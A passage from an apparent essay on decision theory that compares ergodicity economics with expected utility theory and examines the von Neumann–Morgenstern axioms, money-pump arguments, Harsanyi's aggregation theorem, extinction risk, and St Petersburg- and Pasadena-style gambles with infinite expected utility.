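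| Rounds | Average wealth (start = 1) | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 100 | 132 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5\times10^{21}$ | $1.3\times10^{-23}$ | 0.01% |

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few players with exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average, while almost everyone else has next to nothing. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), computer programs that learn by trial and error were trained to maximise expected return on a version of the bet that let them choose how much to stake. They still learned to play in ways that shrank their wealth.

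A quantity is ergodic if its average over many players at one time equals its average for one player over a long time. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters and Murray Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, therefore advise a person to maximise the growth rate she will experience over time. If gains and losses are added to her wealth, with stakes that do not depend on it, this means maximising expected money. If they multiply her wealth, it means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) applies the second case to the St Petersburg game and derives a finite price without mentioning utility. A player with log utility would pay the same price, about 10.95 dollars if she owns 1,000.

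Peters's approach explains why a sensible person might turn down a bet with a positive average, and why caution might depend on whether gains and losses multiply. But expected utility theory could already explain the refusal by ordinary risk aversion, as Collins points out in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*. A gamma above about one half is enough to make a person refuse even a single round. But a player who may stake a quarter of her wealth should accept, because her wealth then typically grows by 0.6 per cent a round. Three players who toss separate coins and split the proceeds equally after each round should also accept, since their wealth typically grows by 1.6 per cent a round.

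Samuelson attacked the same idea decades earlier, when its advocates were followers of Kelly. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes a 1974 paper in which Robert Merton and Samuelson describe the hope that maximising expected log wealth would give "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action". They rejected it for much the same reason Samuelson had rejected his colleague's answer. A Kelly gambler will almost surely end up richer than someone who stakes a different fraction, but the rare exceptions can matter enough to outweigh all the other cases.

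Toda shows how much the choice matters for an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe asset. Let $\mu-r$ be the extra return she expects on shares and $\sigma$ their volatility. To maximise growth, she should put a fraction $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ of her wealth in shares. If she has CRRA utility, she should divide this fraction by gamma. With an extra return of 5 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, she would borrow and hold 125 per cent of her wealth in shares under the growth rule, but hold only 42 per cent under CRRA utility with a gamma of 3. The two theories agree only if gamma is 1. As Toda admits, this will not persuade someone who already rejects expected utility theory. He complains that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions and has little to offer on ordinary problems, such as how much to save over a lifetime.

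Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply to Peters's claim that expected utility theory wrongly assumes ergodicity. They say the theory assumes nothing about time. It ranks probability distributions, and the decision may be a single choice by one person. They also offer a counterexample to the growth rule. A person with 10,000 dollars faces three rounds of one of two processes. In process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000, which leaves her with a small fraction of a cent. In process B, each round multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$. Process B gives her 10 million dollars with a probability above 0.999. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the expected change in the base-10 logarithm of her wealth is −3 per round, against about −19 for B.

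Almost everyone would choose B. Peters could answer that three rounds are not a long run, but people do have to make decisions about three rounds. The example also counts against log utility, which ranks the two processes as the growth rule does. Like log utility, the growth rule forbids any risk of extinction if we treat extinction as zero wealth. Every realistic option carries some such risk, so we could not use the rule to choose between them.

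The experimental evidence is also disputed. David Meder and colleagues gave participants about 150 dollars and 312 choices between coin-flip gambles, once with outcomes that added to or subtracted from their money and once with outcomes that multiplied it. Participants were more cautious with the multiplied outcomes, as Peters would predict. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated every choice as if its result were paid out, when only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards the final payment and that payment was capped at about 560 dollars. Multiplied outcomes are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more careful when they do not know the odds.

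### The rule or the utility function?

An expected utility maximiser can refuse Cowen's game. If having no world has a utility of 0, she should accept another round only if doubling the number of worlds multiplies her utility by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96. With CRRA utility, she should refuse if gamma is above about 0.03. She will therefore refuse even the first round unless she values a second Earth almost exactly as much as the first. Bankman-Fried's difficulty came from his risk-neutrality about welfare, which expected utility theory permits but does not require.

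A high chance of ruin does not by itself make a choice irrational. A patient who will otherwise die within days may sensibly accept an operation that only one patient in ten survives. The choice depends on what she would lose by gambling as well as on the odds. Repeating a gamble can make the potential loss larger than it looks. A society that accepts a 1 per cent risk of extinction every decade has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Even in the first decade, it risks everything that later generations would have had. Expected utility theory can allow for this by including those generations in the utility of survival.

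But suppose the prizes are set in utility, so that each win doubles the player's utility, however many worlds that takes, and a loss reduces it to 0. If her utility has no upper limit, such prizes are always conceivable, and a concave utility function no longer gives her a reason to stop. Each further round raises her expected utility by 2 per cent. Planning to stop after 101 rounds is therefore better than planning to stop after 100, and the same is true of every later round, so no stopping point is best. Yet if she never stops, she loses everything with probability one. This problem does count against the rule of maximising expected utility, at least when it is combined with unbounded utility.

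If the game must end after 100 rounds, the plan with the highest expected utility is to play them all, with a survival chance of $6\times10^{-30}$. The long-run argument cannot support this plan, because the player will never experience the average that the plan maximises. Defending the plan requires a reason to follow expected utility in a one-off choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to supply one from axioms about preference that do not involve repetition.

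## The axioms behind expected utility

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed a few conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

### Four conditions on preference

Let $A \succ B$ mean that the agent prefers lottery $A$ to lottery $B$, $A \sim B$ that she is indifferent between them, and $A \succsim B$ that she either prefers $A$ or is indifferent. A sure outcome counts as a lottery. The lottery $pA+(1-p)B$ gives her $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

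Completeness requires her to have a view about any two lotteries:

$$A\succsim B \quad\text{or}\quad B\succsim A.$$

The completeness axiom requires someone with job offers from a school and a law firm to prefer one of them or be indifferent between them. She violates it if she cannot rank the jobs and still cannot when the school offers an extra 100 dollars. If she were indifferent, the extra money would make her prefer the school.

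Transitivity requires her rankings to fit together:

$$\text{if } A\succsim B \text{ and } B\succsim C, \text{ then } A\succsim C.$$

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 whose preferences violate transitivity. She prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000. In both cases, the higher rank matters more to her than the extra 500 dollars. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays 1,000 dollars more.

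Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering. If $A\succ B\succ C$, there must be probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

$$pA+(1-p)C\;\succ\;B\;\succ\;qA+(1-q)C.$$

For example, Anna prefers a 99 per cent chance of 100 dollars to a sure 40 dollars, and prefers the sure 40 dollars to a 1 per cent chance of 100 dollars.

Independence requires that a preference survive mixing. For any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

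$$\text{if } A\succ B, \text{ then } pA+(1-p)C\;\succ\;pB+(1-p)C.$$

Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

### From preferences to numbers

The proof builds the utilities one at a time. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an example. Suppose an agent likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is assigned a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. She would swap a strawberry for a gamble between a banana and a coconut if the chance of the banana were high enough, but not if it were very low. The axioms guarantee that exactly one probability in between leaves her indifferent, and that probability is the strawberry's utility. Suppose it is 0.6 for a strawberry and 0.3 for an apple.

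Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the strawberry or the apple. Independence lets us replace each fruit with the gamble that she finds equally good. We then have a lottery in two stages that always ends in a banana or a coconut, and her chance of a banana is

$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.3=0.45.$$

The coin toss therefore has a utility of 0.45, which is also its expected utility. The same replacement reduces any lottery over these fruits to a single chance of a banana, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance. The multiplying and adding come from the laws of probability, so she doesn't need to care about averages. But she must care only about the final probabilities, regardless of how many stages the lottery has.

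The method also works if there is no best or worst outcome. If she prefers grapes to bananas, and values a banana the same as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of grapes and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut, then grapes have a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Once we have chosen the zero and the unit, her preferences fix every other number. Squaring the utilities would keep the fruits in the same order, but the strawberry would then have a utility of 0.36 and the scale would predict the wrong choices between gambles.

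### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that these numbers measure welfare. Quiggin (2002) writes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the scale had any such normative significance. The strawberry's 0.6, like Anna's 40 dollars, may partly reflect caution about gambles.

The theorem also doesn't determine how curved utility should be. CRRA agents with a gamma of 0, 1 or 9 can all satisfy the axioms, provided no outcome has a utility of minus infinity. Whether the axioms put an upper limit on utility depends on how they treat lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

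If each win in a game doubles the player's utility, and losing everything has a utility of 0, then the first prize has twice the utility of the present world. That is true only if she would give up the present world for an even chance of the prize. For a prize with $2^{100}$ times the utility of the present world, she would have to accept a chance of about 1 in $10^{30}$ of getting it and otherwise lose everything. Someone who would refuse this gamble for any prize can still satisfy the axioms, but nobody could offer her the game, because no prize would have enough utility for her. The theorem therefore gives a reason to play all 100 rounds only to someone who already has very unusual preferences. People who think that utility measures welfare, and that welfare has no limit, need a further argument for playing.

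Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as with dice. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If an agent would rather win 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads, she considers rain more than 50 per cent likely. Comparing rain with other chances narrows the figure down. Savage replaced independence with the sure-thing principle, under which she ignores any state where both acts have the same outcome. Common choices in Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems violate this principle. Savage's probabilities are degrees of belief, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could instead use objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence supports. Which kind of probability is used matters for human extinction,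 because there is no record of how often it happens, and two people can both satisfy Savage's axioms while one puts the risk at 1 per cent and the other at 50.

### Money pumps

The best-known defence of the axioms is that someone who violates them can become a money pump, an agent whom others can exploit by getting her to pay for what she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, the academic starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean 20 dollars to swap it for the assistant post, another 20 to swap that for the associate post, and 20 more to return to the full professorship. She ends up with the contract she began with and has lost 60 dollars.

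She could avoid this trap by looking ahead, but that would not save her from the next one. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance. He will first ask for 20 dollars to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She knows that she would accept the assistant post at the end, so she would take the associate post before that. She would rather pay 20 dollars and remain a full professor than end up in the associate post, so she pays, even though she could have kept her position for free by refusing all three offers.

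Independence is more controversial than transitivity. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, says that a great deal of the theory's structure depends on this axiom and calls the other three relatively uncontroversial. Suppose Clara prefers a sure 1 million dollars to a coin toss for 3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of 1 million, because she may get nothing either way and so goes for the larger prize. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference requires 1 million dollars to have more than half the utility of 3 million, and her second requires it to have less than half, so no utilities fit both. Maurice Allais's well-known choices have a similar pattern.

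We can turn Clara's preferences into a decision tree. She holds a ticket for a wheel that stops on green two times in three. If it does, she gets a coin toss for 3 million dollars, and otherwise she gets nothing. A dealer plans to offer her a sure 1 million dollars in exchange for the coin toss if the wheel stops on green. Before the spin, he tells her that he won't make this offer if she pays him 10 dollars now. Clara has three plans.

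| Plan | Green (2/3) | Red (1/3) | Clara's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay, then keep the coin toss | coin toss for 3 million | nothing | best |
| Pay 10 dollars | coin toss for 3 million, less 10 dollars | loses 10 dollars | second |
| Refuse to pay, then take the sure million | 1 million | nothing | worst |

Reasoning backwards, Clara sees that if the wheel stops on green, she will face a choice between a sure million and a coin toss for 3 million, and she will take the million. Refusing to pay before the spin therefore amounts to choosing the worst plan, so she pays the 10 dollars. She ends up exactly 10 dollars worse off than with the best plan, whatever the wheel and the coin do.

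Clara is dynamically inconsistent because she would abandon the plan she now thinks best, even though she will learn nothing she had not allowed for. An agent who satisfies independence does not have this problem, because her preference if the spin lands on green is the same as it was before the spin.

The tree rules out only a reversal of preference. Clara could still prefer $A$ to $B$ but be indifferent between the two mixtures, and the theorem requires ruling that out too. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that versions of independence differ in how much they support expected utility and in the assumptions needed to defend them. To exclude indifference, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a principle that making one possible outcome worse makes a lottery worse.

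### Sticking to the plan

Clara could decide before the spin to refuse both offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Another forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, argues against Gustafsson that an agent with a memory can look at the full tree and choose a plan for all of it.

Gustafsson replies that this is harder to justify than it sounds. When the wheel stops on green, Clara prefers the sure million, all things considered, so if she keeps the coin toss she acts against her own preference. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, then her original preferences were the problem. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, so having made it gives her no reason to follow it.

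His reply relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in the tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Once the wheel has stopped on green, Clara should ignore what would have happened on red. But this is very close to independence, which requires her to ignore the outcome that two lotteries share. Someone who judges the risk of a whole plan at once has the same reason to reject both. The money pump shows that Clara cannot keep her preferences, choose only by what can still happen and also avoid paying the dealer, but not which of these she should give up, though acting against her present preference is a real drawback.

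Looking ahead also matters for people who obey all the axioms. Suppose a dealer offers a customer an endless series of trades and pays her a little more at each one, but takes everything back and charges a fee if she never stops. As in Cowen's doubling game, making one more trade is always better than stopping now, but accepting every trade loses money. Gustafsson answers that she cannot be rationally required to accept them all, because she would foresee the loss and refuse the first. He concedes that wherever she stops, she gives up a sure gain. Money pumps can therefore count against Clara only if paying for nothing is irrational in a way that missing a gain is not.

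Completeness is less well supported than the forum post suggests. A person who cannot rank the school and the law firm might swap the school's offer for the law firm's, then swap that for the school's offer minus 100 dollars. She can avoid the loss by refusing the first swap. Gustafsson gives a longer series of offers that leaves even a cautious agent worse off, but the argument relies on several more principles about how she should choose when she has no preference.

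### A chance of death for a candy bar

Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to accept any chance of death for the second bar. This violates continuity, which requires her to accept some sufficiently small chance. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance is 1 in 10 million. If death has a utility of 0 and two bars have a utility of 1, one bar has a utility of 0.9999999. Dying is then about 10 million times as bad for her as missing the second bar, so she can satisfy continuity and still value her life highly.

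Gustafsson argues that refusing a risk of death at every probability has a strange result. Someone who does this would give up a fixed amount, such as half a candy bar, to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, or even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance. A dealer could take the half bar, and the trade would almost certainly make no difference to whether she lived. Gustafsson calls this only almost a money-pump argument, because she does get a slightly better chance of survival. He also points out that a rule that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the next worst, and so on, satisfies the other three axioms. No dealer can force a sure loss on someone who follows this rule.

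The better argument against such a rule is that everyday options nearly always differ slightly in their risk of death, as with the 10-dollar bill across the street, so her preference for two bars would matter only when the risks were exactly equal. A government that gave human extinction the same priority would have to choose school and tax policies by their tiny effects on extinction risk.

### From one person to a society

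In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied the axioms to choices that affect many people. He assumed that they hold both for each person's ranking of prospects and for the moral ranking of prospects for everyone together. He connected the individual rankings to the moral one with a Pareto principle: if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that one prospect is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

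These premises force the moral ranking to add up individual utilities. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both, so the tosses are equally good. Writing $W$ for moral utility, with Ann's fruit first,

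$$\tfrac12W(\text{apple, strawberry})+\tfrac12W(\text{coconut, coconut})=\tfrac12W(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

If two coconuts have a moral utility of 0, the moral utility of pleasing both Ann and Bob is the sum of the moral utilities of pleasing each alone. Mongin (1994) gives the general form as $u=\sum_i a_iu_i+b$, where $u$ is moral utility, $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, and $a_i$ and $b$ are constants. If it also doesn't matter morally who has which level of welfare, everyone gets the same weight $a_i$.

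Many economists and philosophers have read this theorem as a proof of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Amartya Sen later criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. The theorem adds up utilities, which need not equal welfare. If each person's utility is the square root of her welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of only 3.16. A utilitarian would rank the two cases equally because total welfare is 10 in both.

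Sen is right about this, but the theorem still restricts how cautious a society can be. Each person's utility function can be curved, but no further curve can be applied to the total. This rules out some kinds of caution, such as that of the health minister who saved 1,000 people for certain instead of accepting an even chance of saving 2,100. If the same 2,100 people are in danger either way, and the 1,000 would be picked at random, the sure option gives each person a 47.6 per cent chance of living and the gamble gives each 50 per cent. Her caution therefore worsens everyone's prospects. She could reply that she should judge outcomes instead of prospects, and some philosophers do apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes. But she would still have to justify to the 2,100 people her refusal of the option that each of them preferred.

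### Shared and separate risks of death

The same reasoning applies to risks that threaten everyone. Consider three ways in which a population of 8 billion might face death.

| Case | Each person's risk | Number who die |
|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | 10% | everyone or no one |
| Random draw | 10% | 800 million |
| Chosen victims | 100% for some, 0% for the rest | 800 million |

Each person has the same 10 per cent chance of dying whether there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies or 800 million people, a tenth of the population, are drawn at random to die. If people care only about their own survival, the Pareto principle makes these two cases equally bad. If it also does not matter who the victims are, the death of any particular group of 800 million is as bad as that of any other, and by independence as bad as a random draw among such groups. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies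 is therefore as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent. By this standard, an economist can weigh extinction risk with the utility function that a typical person applies to her own risk of death.

The conclusion holds only if the people now alive are the only ones who count. If 80 billion people would live later provided some of the present population survives, the expected loss is 8.8 billion lives under the shared risk and still 0.8 billion under the random draw. Parents who want their children to outlive them may also find the shared risk worse, although the random draw leaves more people in mourning.

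The argument also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Two people may both consent to a duel because each is sure of winning. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, so they restrict the Pareto principle to choices that involve identical beliefs. Zuber (2015) found that for a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, consistent aggregation is possible only if everyone maximises subjective expected utility with the same beliefs. People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is cannot simply pool their preferences as Harsanyi proposed.

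### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for fairness. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob need it equally, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. By the independence axiom, tossing a coin for it must be exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

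One reply is that coin tosses are useful only because they prevent favouritism. This does not seem to be the whole truth, since Bob could reasonably complain even if an impartial official had given Ann the dose without a toss. Another reply is that a society that always prefers tossing a coin to handing over the dose would never stop, because after the coin picked Ann it would prefer to toss again. The obvious answer is that Bob has already had his chance, but this gives weight to something that can no longer happen, as Clara would if she stuck to her plan.

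The most common defence is to include fairness in the outcomes. Ann getting the medicine after a fair toss is then a different and better outcome than Ann getting it without one, so preferring the toss no longer violates independence. This saves the axiom, but Clara could similarly say that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than getting nothing otherwise, and her choices would then satisfy independence too. Gustafsson's rule is to treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right, but then we cannot use the axioms to judge anyone's choices irrational until we have decided what it is rational to care about.

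Diamond's objection gives a reason to think that killing 800 million chosen victims is worse than killing 800 million by a random draw, but no reason to think that a shared risk of extinction is worse than the draw, because both expose everyone equally. Someone who cares about equal results should prefer the shared risk, since everyone then lives or dies together. If a 10 per cent chance of extinction still seems much worse than 800 million certain deaths, the most plausible reason is the loss of all later generations.

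## Gambles with infinite expected utility

If extinction is so bad because it prevents all later generations, there may be no limit to how good a future can be, since a future with more happy people would be better. Someone who thinks there is no limit has an unbounded utility function. Even if that function is concave, she still faces the St Petersburg paradox, because a gamble's prizes can grow fast enough to make its expected utility infinite.

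### Menger's construction

Menger's 1934 German essay explains how to choose prizes that give a gamble infinite expected utility. He notes in the English version, *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), that he had essentially completed the essay by 1923. If a utility function has no upper limit, then for every $n$ some prize has a utility of at least $2^n$. The player wins that prize if the first heads comes on toss $n$. Each toss then adds at least 1 to her expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

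With log utility, $u(x)=\ln x$, the prize for toss $n$ has to be $e^{2^n}$ dollars.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize (dollars) | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 54.60 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

A woman who owns 1 million dollars has a log utility of 13.8. She should hand over her whole fortune for a single play, although she has a 3/4 chance of ending up with less than 55 dollars. The game does not even have to be endless. If it stops after 14 tosses and pays 1 dollar when all of them are tails, its expected utility is 14, which is still more than 13.8. (The top prize would be a sum of more than 7,000 digits.)

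In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters claims that mathematical errors in Menger's essay invalidate its conclusion about log utility. But readers can check the sum in the table themselves. Peters's own growth rule also ranks this game as log utility does, so the millionaire would make the same choice under either.

The construction also works for unbounded utility functions that rise more slowly than the logarithm, but the prizes must be larger. It fails for a CRRA function with a gamma above 1, because its utility has an upper limit. Such a limit causes other problems when stakes are very large. From here, we can set the prizes directly in units of utility, so that the player wins $2^n$ units if the first heads comes on toss $n$.

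### More than any prize it can pay

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a gambler, Lin, who values every dollar equally, so dollars can stand for units of utility. If the game paid nothing after $n$ tails, it would be worth $n$ dollars to her. The full game always pays at least as much as this shortened one and might pay more, so it is worth more than $n$ dollars to her, whatever $n$ is. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use this argument to defend paying any finite amount to play.

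Suppose Lin has something that she values more than any amount of money, such as true love. She should not exchange it for a ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite amount. The ticket is therefore worth less than anything she values more than every finite sum. Since it is also worth more than every finite sum, nothing she could give for it would be a fair exchange.

This loses her money when she trades. Lin has a ticket for one St Petersburg game, and a stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a second game, played with a different coin, and to add 100 dollars. The trip to meet him costs only 50 dollars, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has been played and that his ticket won 16 dollars. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than the 116 dollars she would get by swapping, so she goes home with her ticket, 50 dollars poorer. She would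 have refused the swap whatever sum his ticket had won, and she could have worked this out before leaving.

She still loses money if she looks ahead. Suppose someone is about to tell her what her ticket has won and then offer to swap it for an unplayed one if she adds 100 dollars. She knows she will accept no matter what the ticket has won. She now thinks that would be a bad trade, so she would pay 50 dollars not to be told.

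Lin resembles Clara, who paid a dealer 10 dollars to withhold an offer that she was free to refuse. Clara violates independence, and Lin violates an extension of it to infinitely many cases, which Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, an agent who would prefer $B$ to $A$ whatever the answer to some question turned out to be should prefer $B$ before she knows the answer, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts independence because of cases like Clara's has nearly the same reason to accept this principle. Lin could avoid her losses by making a plan and sticking to it, but they regard this as giving up on using decision theory to guide her later choices. So people who think Clara is irrational should be uneasy about unbounded utility, but anyone who defends Clara by letting her keep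 to a plan can defend Lin in the same way.

If the game has infinite expected utility, maximising expected utility also fails to rank some gambles above others that are clearly worse. Half of infinity is still infinity, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between a ticket to the game and a coin toss for a ticket. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game (2008) always pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game on the same tosses. It is obviously better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so the rule ranks them as equal.

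### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004) invented a game that has no expected utility at all, finite or infinite. If the first heads comes on toss $n$ and $n$ is odd, the player wins $2^n/n$ units, and if $n$ is even she loses $2^n/n$. She therefore wins 2 units if heads comes at once, loses 2 if it comes on the second toss, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding in the order of the tosses gives

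$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\tfrac15-\cdots=\ln2\approx0.69.$$

Nover and Hájek then imagine that the casino has written each payoff on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is the same, but suppose we now add one win and then two losses, over and over:

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac14+\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac16\right)-\tfrac18+\cdots=\tfrac12-\tfrac14+\tfrac16-\tfrac18+\cdots=\tfrac12\ln2.$$

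In this order, the same terms add up to half as much. The wins alone have an infinite sum and so do the losses, so we can make the total any number we like by taking more of one or the other early on. The expected utility rule gives no reason to prefer one order. It also gives no reason to prefer the Altadena game, even though every payoff in that game is 1 unit higher.

### Offers that nobody could honour

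Jeffrey, who called anyone offering the St Petersburg game a liar, also considered the objection that a government could print the prize money. He replied that a "billion billion dollar bill" would cause so much inflation that its owner would gain little from it. This is a good reply for money, but it does not apply to prizes specified in utility.

Hájek and Smithson reply to Jeffrey that any credence in the offer above zero makes its expected utility infinite again. This also affects everyday choices. If Lin gives some tiny probability to meeting an honest St Petersburg dealer at work, and another to one telephoning her at home, then going to work and staying at home both have infinite expected utility. Expected utility could no longer rank any of her ordinary options. She can avoid this by giving such offers a probability of exactly zero, but on the usual rule for learning from evidence,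 nothing she later saw could raise that probability, and it is hard to justify so much confidence about what the universe might contain.

Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that infinite expectations can also arise when nobody is offering a bet. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, $r$, every year. It then survives for about $1/r$ years on average. If we do not know $r$ and consider every value between 0 and 1 per cent equally likely, humanity's expected survival time is infinite.

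| Yearly risk | Probability | Average survival (years) | Added to expected survival (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 1/2 | 139 | 69 |
| 0.25% to 0.5% | 1/4 | 277 | 69 |
| 0.125% to 0.25% | 1/8 | 555 | 69 |
| each further halving | halves | doubles | 69 |

This is the St Petersburg game with years of survival as the prizes. If each year has the same value, the future has infinite expected value, even though it is certain to end.

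A minimum yearly risk makes the sum finite, just as a limit on the casino's bank does. If the minimum is one in a billion, expected survival is only about 1,600 years, and lowering it a thousandfold adds about 700. The physical world may well impose a minimum, but an agent with unbounded utility has to be certain that it does, because any credence in the original assumption would make the expected utility infinite again.

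### When the axioms require bounded utility

Another argument against these games is that the axioms of expected utility theory already rule out the preferences behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms of Frank Ramsey, of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage all entail that utility has an upper limit, because they include continuity. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't entail such a limit if every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Continuity then excludes a prize of infinite utility but allows ever larger finite ones. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, a small prize 1 and a large prize $N$, the agent values the small prize exactly as much as a $1/N$ chance of the large one. Such a probability exists for every $N$, so continuity holds with no limit on $N$.

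The limit on utility appears when the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. If her utility is unbounded, she must rank the St Petersburg game. Since the game dominates its shortened versions, any chance $p > 0$ of playing it is better than $p\times n$ units of utility for every $n$, so it is better than the small prize however small $p$ is. But continuity requires some mixture of the game and nothing to be worse than the small prize. An agent who satisfies the four axioms over all such lotteries and respects dominance must therefore have bounded utility.

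Savage's axioms also require utility to be bounded, which he did not foresee. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this later. Savage let an act attach any outcome to any state of the world and required the agent to rank all acts. Wakker thinks requiring a complete ranking is the mistake, and proves that relaxing this requirement while keeping Savage's other axioms allows unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms that cover some infinite lotteries without requiring utility to be bounded. Under these axioms, every lottery the agent ranks has finite expected utility. A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, changes Savage's axioms so that they admit the St Petersburg game but exclude versions in which every second prize is a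 loss.

Russell and Isaacs keep completeness and give up continuity. They extend independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries, which they call countable independence. This rules out Lin's preferences but lets one outcome be infinitely better than another. For example, someone might care most about her chance of a trip to the aquarium and consider her chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. Utility is then a list of numbers, each between fixed limits, and the agent compares two lotteries by the first number on which their expectations differ.

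| Lotteries the agent has to rank | Conditions | Must utility have a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many outcomes | von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms | No |
| Some infinite lotteries, all with finite expected utility | Fishburn's axioms | No |
| Every lottery over a countable list of outcomes | The four axioms and dominance | Yes |
| Every act | Savage's axioms | Yes |
| Every lottery over a countable list of outcomes | Countable independence without continuity | Yes for each number in the list, but infinite differences in value remain possible |

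The axioms therefore give a reason to limit utility only if one thinks a rational agent must be able to rank every conceivable infinite gamble. Russell and Isaacs doubt their own conclusion. They consider a man like Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem coherent to them, but those preferences also lead to a St Petersburg game and to Lin's losses.

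### Ranking the games without a limit

Colyvan's relative expected utility theory keeps unbounded utility and compares two options state by state. In each state we take the difference between their utilities, multiply it by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

$$\sum_i p_i\left(u(A_i)-u(B_i)\right).$$

If the sum is positive, $A$ is better. The Petrograd game beats the St Petersburg game by 1, and the Altadena game beats the Pasadena game by 1. If the Petrograd game paid 1 unit less than the St Petersburg game on the hundredth toss, and 1 more on every other, it would no longer be sure to do better, but Colyvan's sum would still be positive, at $1-1/2^{99}$.

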